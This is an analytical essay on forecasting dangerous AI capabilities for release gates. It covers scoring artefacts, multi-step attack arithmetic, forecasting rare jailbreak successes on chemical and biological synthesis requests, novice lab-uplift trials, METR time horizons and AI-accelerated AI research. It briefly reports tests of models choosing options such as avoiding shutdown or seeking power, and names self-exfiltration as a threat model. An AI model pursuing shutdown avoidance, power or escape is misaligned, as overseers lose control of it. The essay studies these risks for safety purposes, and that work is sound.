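Many tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice, a format that itself makes scores harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions across five families of models to find the stage of scoring at which results stop tracking computing power.

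A model gives every possible answer a probability. On about 90% of the questions in one science exam, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75). Scoring then compares the correct answer with the wrong options by rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

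Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 60%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, and these changes do not cancel out over many questions.

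This finding bears on an older dispute about whether emergence is real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps are artifacts of the scoring rule or of too few test questions. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score on that test goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. If the test gave partial credit for each correct digit, the score would rise gradually.

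Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Lourie and colleagues cite one group that described some improvements as "stubbornly emergent", and Schaeffer and colleagues cite another that found abilities predictable only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Even a smooth curve can be hard to predict. In Schaeffer's later results, the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the model's probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation with computing power, although it can make a jump look gradual.

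Whether the jump is an artifact matters little for a gate, because harm is often all-or-nothing, like scoring on the ten-digit test. For example, an attacker who gets nine-tenths of the way through making a pathogen still doesn't have one. Partial credit can give forecasters an earlier signal, but they still have to convert it into the probability of complete success.

### Many steps, one outcome

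If an attack takes 20 steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 90% to 98% increases the attack's chance of success from 12% to 67%. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker can retry each failed step once.

| Success per step | All 20 steps, no retries | All 20 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
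| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 98% | 67% | 99% |

Small forecasting errors grow in the same way. A forecaster who predicts 93% success per step when the true rate is 96% is off by three points, which most benchmark forecasters would be happy with. But over 20 steps, the predicted chance of overall success is 23%, while the true chance is 44%.

Retries make an even bigger difference. They help only if the attacker notices the failure, has the means to try again and hasn't already been caught. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try thousands of times. An intruder in a live network may set off an alarm at the first mistake, and a novice in a laboratory may not find out for days that an early step went wrong. The same success rate per step can therefore mean very different levels of danger in different fields.

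Success at different steps may also be correlated. Suppose half of all attackers have a 99% chance of completing each step and the other half have an 81% chance. The average per step is still 90%, but the overall success rate is 42% instead of 12%, because the skilled half usually finishes. A company that tested each step on a different group of people would miss this correlation.

Dependence between repeated attempts, by contrast, makes retries less useful. Some evidence comes from *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan molecular cloning, a routine laboratory method for assembling pieces of DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a sound protocol 27% of the time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts per task would leave about 2 of the 50 tasks unsolved. In fact, 14 remained unsolved, so the model must have been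 failing repeatedly on the same tasks.

The models could perform many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them into a complete plan. They rarely lacked basic knowledge, and most failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check. The ability is hard to forecast because a modest improvement, such as a model learning to check its own plans, could turn many near misses into successes at once. Scores on a test of the separate operations would barely change.

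### Rare behavior in a widely used model

Testers might try a few thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. If each request had a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a million requests would have a 63% chance of producing them at least once. Testers who tried 1,000 requests would see none 99.9% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from small samples. They started from the fact that a prompt the model nearly always refuses still has some small chance of working. They measured this chance, p, for every prompt in the sample, and then studied how it rises among the most dangerous prompts. If p(n) is the chance for a prompt so effective that only one in n is better, their method assumes that

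−log p(n) = K·n^(−γ)

for large n, where K and γ are constants. The researchers estimated them from the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample.

Suppose the one-in-100 prompt works once in a million tries, and the one-in-1,000 prompt works once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The one-in-100,000 prompt would then work about once in 60 tries, and the one-in-a-million prompt about once in 15. A developer could forecast the danger before any test had produced a harmful answer.

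The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers checked the model's full answers for a key ingredient. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

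Jones and colleagues also applied the method to multiple-choice questions with options such as avoiding shutdown or seeking power, using thousands of different instructions to the model. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 on questions where no sampled instruction had made the model favor the bad option, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

This is one of the more useful methods available for deciding whether to release a model, but it has limits. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. They also assumed that real prompts resemble the test prompts, whereas attackers change their approach when it fails and share what works. The method also needs a finished model to query, so it can't help a company decide whether to train one.

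### From test scores to harm

A further problem is that most biology tests don't measure exactly the right thing, because they only ask the model questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) article by one of the people who later tested what such scores meant in practice.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. For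 eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day, with goals and a list of supplies but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had made them.

The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The median forecaster had predicted 27% for the AI group, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

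The secondary results were more favorable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks in the trial, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6.

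The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from roughly 2% to 13%. If a company had set a red line at a 10% success rate on these tasks, this eight-week trial with 153 people could not have shown whether the models had crossed it.

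AI helped novices much more on written tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices models from the same period and had them answer biology questions and do computer-based tasks. With AI, their odds of a correct answer were about four times as high. On the virology test they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts. Only ten people did the written tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did.

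The models' extensive knowledge may have helped so little because novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill in handling cells and equipment that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also have asked poor questions or failed to recognize bad answers. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more practice with the models might not have helped.

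*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another cause, found by rereading the conversations and laboratory notebooks: the models had often given wrong advice. In the DNA assembly task, 60 members of the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of their choices as correct. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

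That is a success rate of 41% among people with a workable plan. If all 60 had had one and had done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice could raise success on this task considerably without any change in manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes.

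The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. Hong and colleagues warned against using it as a worst-case estimate even for the models they tested, since a determined attacker could add better software or specialized biology tools. But the trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let people do the tasks separately. *BenchBench-Cloning* shows that models still often fail at planning a full cloning project. A new trial could find a much larger benefit or another small one, and nobody can tell which from the written scores.

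Companies also cannot easily learn how test scores translate into laboratory success, because each trial supplies only one data point. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's article proposes a trial about every six months to check the written tests, though only for models that a company can still withdraw or restrict. Tests in other fields have similar gaps. A hacking exercise may lack the defenders of a real network, and the length of the tasks a model can complete is only a proxy for how well it would operate unsupervised.

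### How far better measurement can help

Part of the difficulty comes from crude measurement, which researchers can reduce by recording the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of marking its answer right or wrong. OpenAI did something similar when it averaged the logarithms of GPT-4's pass rates. In a 2026 review of the field, Lourie and colleagues concluded that well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity in test scores.

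Scoring the steps of a task separately also helps. In the novice trial, the main result showed no benefit from AI, but the stage-by-stage results pointed fairly consistently to a small one. A company that tracked these results across models could notice progress long before anyone completed the whole task. But it could not estimate the probability of harm from those scores without knowing how often people can retry and whether the same people fail at every step. With a 90% success rate per step, the overall probability could be 12% or 82% depending on these factors, and only trials of the complete task can show which is right.

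An upper limit is more promising for a gate, and forecasters can set one for a sequence of steps as well as for a test score. A sequence can't succeed more often than its hardest necessary step. If forecasters were confident that novices would succeed at one unavoidable step less than 1% of the time, even with the next model's help and repeated attempts, they could put the whole attack below 1% without estimating the other 19 steps. That limit doesn't hold if attackers can find another route, buy the missing material or hire someone with the skill. The method also works only while models are clearly too weak at some essential step. Once every step looks feasible, a cautious upper limit will be high enough to stop every model, so it won't help the company choose between them.

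Biology may already be close to that point. Companies used to argue that a model was safe because it scored below experts on written tests, but leading models now beat experts on most of them, according to METR's article. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other on a test about pathogens that could serve as weapons, where a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Even an accurate forecast of the next model's score on that test would be of little use in judging whether the model could help a novice complete the laboratory work.

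## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Most tests have a top score, and forecasting the next result is of little use once models get close to it, as they have on biology tests. Task length has no such limit, so METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time, which can in principle run from seconds to years.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that it can work unattended for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

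### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

METR measured how long each task takes by timing professionals in software, machine learning and security, who had about five years' experience on average. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure.

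They fitted an S-curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in parentheses is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes and 20% of tasks that take about 10 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the 50% point is halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(24 × 600) = 120 minutes. Either of the two results then gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and the curve predicts that it will solve 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. A real fit uses the results from all the tasks.

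The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. On this line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon but was four to six times shorter. At that pace, models would succeed at a task 80% of the time about 14 months after they could do it half the time, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A company that wants to delegate work to an agent cares about the higher success rate. A gate may need to use a lower one, because an attacker who can try many times may accept a 10% success rate. For the model in the example,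 the 10% horizon is about 26 hours.

But models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as they did when planning DNA cloning, so retries add less than this suggests. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Revisions to the trend

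Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend line, a sign that progress might have sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

METR revised its estimates in January 2026, after enlarging its task set to 228 tasks and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

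Part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. When METR tested older models on the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, described the new pace as tenfold growth a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows what each rate implies for a model with a five-hour horizon, close to the horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The last column gives the time until the horizon reaches 167 hours, one month of human work.

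| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours | 35 months |
| January 2026 update, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours | 22 months |
| Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours | 18 months |
| January 2026 update, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours | 15 months |

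All four rates describe the same series of models, but after one year the fastest predicts a task length five times that of the slowest. A company with a red line at 40 hours would expect to stay below it for the next year under the first two rates and to cross it under the other two.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues predicted that models would be able to complete 167-hour tasks around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They noted that this interval left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results would carry over to real work. They also calculated that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, models would reach this task length in 2027 or even late 2026.

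Later models give a rough check on the seven-month trend. On the newer task set, o3 had a horizon of about two hours. The old trend would have given about five and a half hours ten months later. Claude Opus 4.6, released at about that time, had a measured horizon of roughly 12 hours, more than twice the trend's prediction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that measurement and explained why her own January forecast already looked too low. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the trend's prediction fell just inside it.

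METR extended the method again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and some estimated to take people far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential.

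Estimated task lengths are a weak point. In the January set, METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. If its estimates were increasingly too high for longer tasks, recent models would seem to be improving faster than they were.

### How precisely METR can measure one model

The interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. If a company had set a warning threshold at 24 hours, it could not have told from this measurement whether the model was well past the threshold or still nine months short of it.

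The interval is so wide because few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. METR reported early in 2026 that even its enlarged set was running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software business, follows METR's rule and excludes models above that level from its trend fit.

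The choice of curve also affects horizon estimates near the top of the scale. The S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR's staff changed Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better.

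Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the drop mainly reflected the model's strength on a few machine-learning problems. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake, lowering its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. Most of these adjustments give a shorter horizon than the headline figure, though METR's staff found that the adjusted estimates generally stayed within the published interval.

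The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. Including failed human attempts, which METR had ignored, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

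The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements because an error that scales every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the slope. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. One possible source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them faster than typical ones would have.

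For long-range planning, the slope of the trend is more useful than its level. Kwa and colleagues noted that their broad conclusion would hold even if every measurement were off by a factor of ten. With a seven-month doubling time, an error that large would move a predicted date by just under two years. A gate also depends on the level, because it has to compare a particular model with a fixed threshold. The buffer needed to cover these errors has to be calculated separately.

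### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection in an August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argued that no measure of AI capability has such a scale, so a rise from 40% to 50% on a test could be a small improvement or an enormous one.

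Time horizons have this problem too, even though an hour is a fixed unit. The hours measure how long tasks take humans, and an extra hour of human work may make a task much harder for an AI at some points on the scale than at others.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found exactly this in METR's data. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of a task's length. The two statisticians replaced the line with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 AI models in the data:

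log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

α is the model's ability. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were on average barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. A small improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, took a much larger improvement. By all 12 measures, the flexible curve was better than the straight line at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit.

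This correction mattered most for GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agreed, and Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. They were more worried about future tasks, because nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours. If it flattens again, a modest improvement could raise the horizon from two days to two months in one release. If it gets steeper, horizon growth could stall even while models keep improving.

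METR accepts part of the objection. It presents the measure as a way to put test results in human terms, and doesn't claim that doubling the horizon doubles the share of work that AI can automate. METR defends the exponential trend by saying that a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much worse, and that it has seen no slowdown that would justify an S-shaped trend.

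Lewis's objection matters little for a gate that relies on testing, because testers only need to know whether a model is above or below a threshold. It matters more for forecasts, because extrapolating assumes that the next doubling of task length will be about as hard to achieve as the last. The evidence for this assumption comes from tasks that take people about a day or less.

### Other fields and tasks that need judgment

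METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time a person needs to answer questions about videos is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed.

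Even within software, a task's length depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model with a ten-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of between half an hour and two hours based on the maintainers' times. METR's published horizons are closer to the contractors' measure because the people it times have no prior knowledge of the tasks.

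Real work is also messier than a test. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This was some evidence that the trend would carry over to real projects, although all of these tasks still had automatic scoring.

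The new tasks of November 2026 were a harder test. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and math. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

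The gap also appears within single models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

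Whether the software trend is a good basis for a gate depends on the danger. Hacking, where success is also easy to check, may well follow it. Running a research program without supervision requires judgment about which questions are worth pursuing, which the software tasks don't test. A gate for that danger based on the software horizon could trigger years too early, or fail to trigger when that judgment suddenly improves.

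### When AI speeds up AI research

Kwa and colleagues listed several reasons why the trend might speed up or slow down. Slower growth in computing power would slow it, while training models as agents, and eventually using AI to do AI research, would speed it up. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the trend would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

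The best evidence on whether progress is instead speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

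The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

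METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

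Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the yearly growth factor. If horizons had been growing 6.9-fold a year, they would then grow 6.9², or nearly 48-fold, a year. METR measured the acceleration on a different scale, so its result does not imply that horizons are growing this fast. But it does suggest that a line fitted to older models could be badly out of date at the company with the strongest research tools.

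Faster AI progress could also speed up AI research, which would accelerate progress further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the overall pace of progress. Because progress also comes from computing power, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for the growing difficulty of new discoveries, Cotra arrived at about ten times, and called the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

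Outsiders may notice such a break late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only after METR added internal models. A regulator that fitted its trend to public releases would have had less warning than the company.

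The speedup has also become harder to measure directly. METR used to compare how fast developers worked with and without AI on randomly chosen tasks. By early 2026, METR considered this method unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back the work they expected AI to speed up most. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than in the raw data.

### Which horizon should count as a red line?

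The most common candidate is 167 hours, or about a month of work. Kwa and colleagues chose it as the target of their forecast for two reasons. First, according to an earlier writer, an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would be better than humans at building large software applications or making new scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to become useful after about a month, so such an AI might be able to learn a job as a person does. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a model with this horizon could cause catastrophic harm.

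These are reasons to watch for the milestone, but they don't establish that 167 hours is dangerous or that 80 hours is safe. To justify a red line, someone would have to start from a particular harm, such as an AI copying itself to outside servers and staying hidden, and know how long each part of the job takes a skilled person, how often the AI could fail before anyone noticed, and how much worse it performs in a defended network than in a test. None of the time-horizon work described here includes that calculation.

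The companies define their thresholds for AI research by its effects instead. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets the threshold at overall progress that is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that July's models had posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

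A threshold based on the pace of research is closer to the actual worry than a number of hours, but it is harder to use as a gate. It may take several months of data to tell that progress has doubled, and the company will have been using the models responsible during those months. With a time horizon, the company can at least measure a model before using it widely inside the company.

METR has nevertheless relied on broader evidence for its recent judgments. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drew mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks, mostly because of its performance on one AI research task and information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

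A horizon could still work as a warning threshold that triggers this kind of closer study. With the tasks METR used until May 2026, the threshold would have to be below 16 hours to be measurable, and Opus 4.6's horizon was already close to that in February. A higher threshold requires longer tasks and reliable measurements of how long people take to complete them. METR has typically timed about four people on each task, so timing a single 167-hour task would take four working months of professional work, even if all four people succeeded.

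## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and AI systems

Human forecasters can use evidence that a fitted trend leaves out, such as news of a different training method or a company's reluctance to publish its hacking scores. They can also answer questions that have no earlier data to extrapolate from, such as whether a company will raise its own risk rating for biology.

### How researchers collect and score forecasts

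Researchers usually put a precisely worded question to a panel and report the median answer. In the Delphi method, panel members see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. Expert surveys have known weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that answers depend on how a question is framed, who takes part, and any figure respondents see first. One remedy is to question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

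LEAP includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. A *superforecaster* is someone with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The original superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. For numerical questions, forecasters can give an interval. Across many questions, 80% intervals should contain the outcome four times out of five.

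The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasts of rare dangers. Suppose each event has a true chance of 2%. A forecaster who always answers 2% will average 0.0196, while one who always answers 0%, and would therefore clear every model, will average 0.0200. Telling them apart with any confidence would take roughly 500 questions.

### Biology

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that it would take until after 2030 for an AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. The institute and SecureBio, one of the test's creators, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025,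 within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second milestone by then, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

A company that had timed its safeguards by the median forecast would have been about five years late.

The participants also made the kind of conditional estimate that an if-then commitment needs. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, but at 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the virology test. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

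The virology condition had come true, so these estimates implied a fivefold increase in risk. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is inexact. Still, it suggests that either the first group overestimated what the test score would mean or the second gave it little weight.

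The second group also predicted the results of the novice biology trial, and this time they overestimated AI. The table shows the share of novices expected to complete all three central laboratory tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed without AI. Both the virologists and the superforecasters expected AI to add 8 to 10 percentage points to the novices' success rate. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from the superforecasters' better performance.

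After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Forecasters therefore underestimated how fast AI would progress on written tests and overestimated how fast it would progress in laboratory work. Shifting all their biology forecasts earlier or later would have improved one set and made the other worse.

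### Hacking, and companies' own risk ratings

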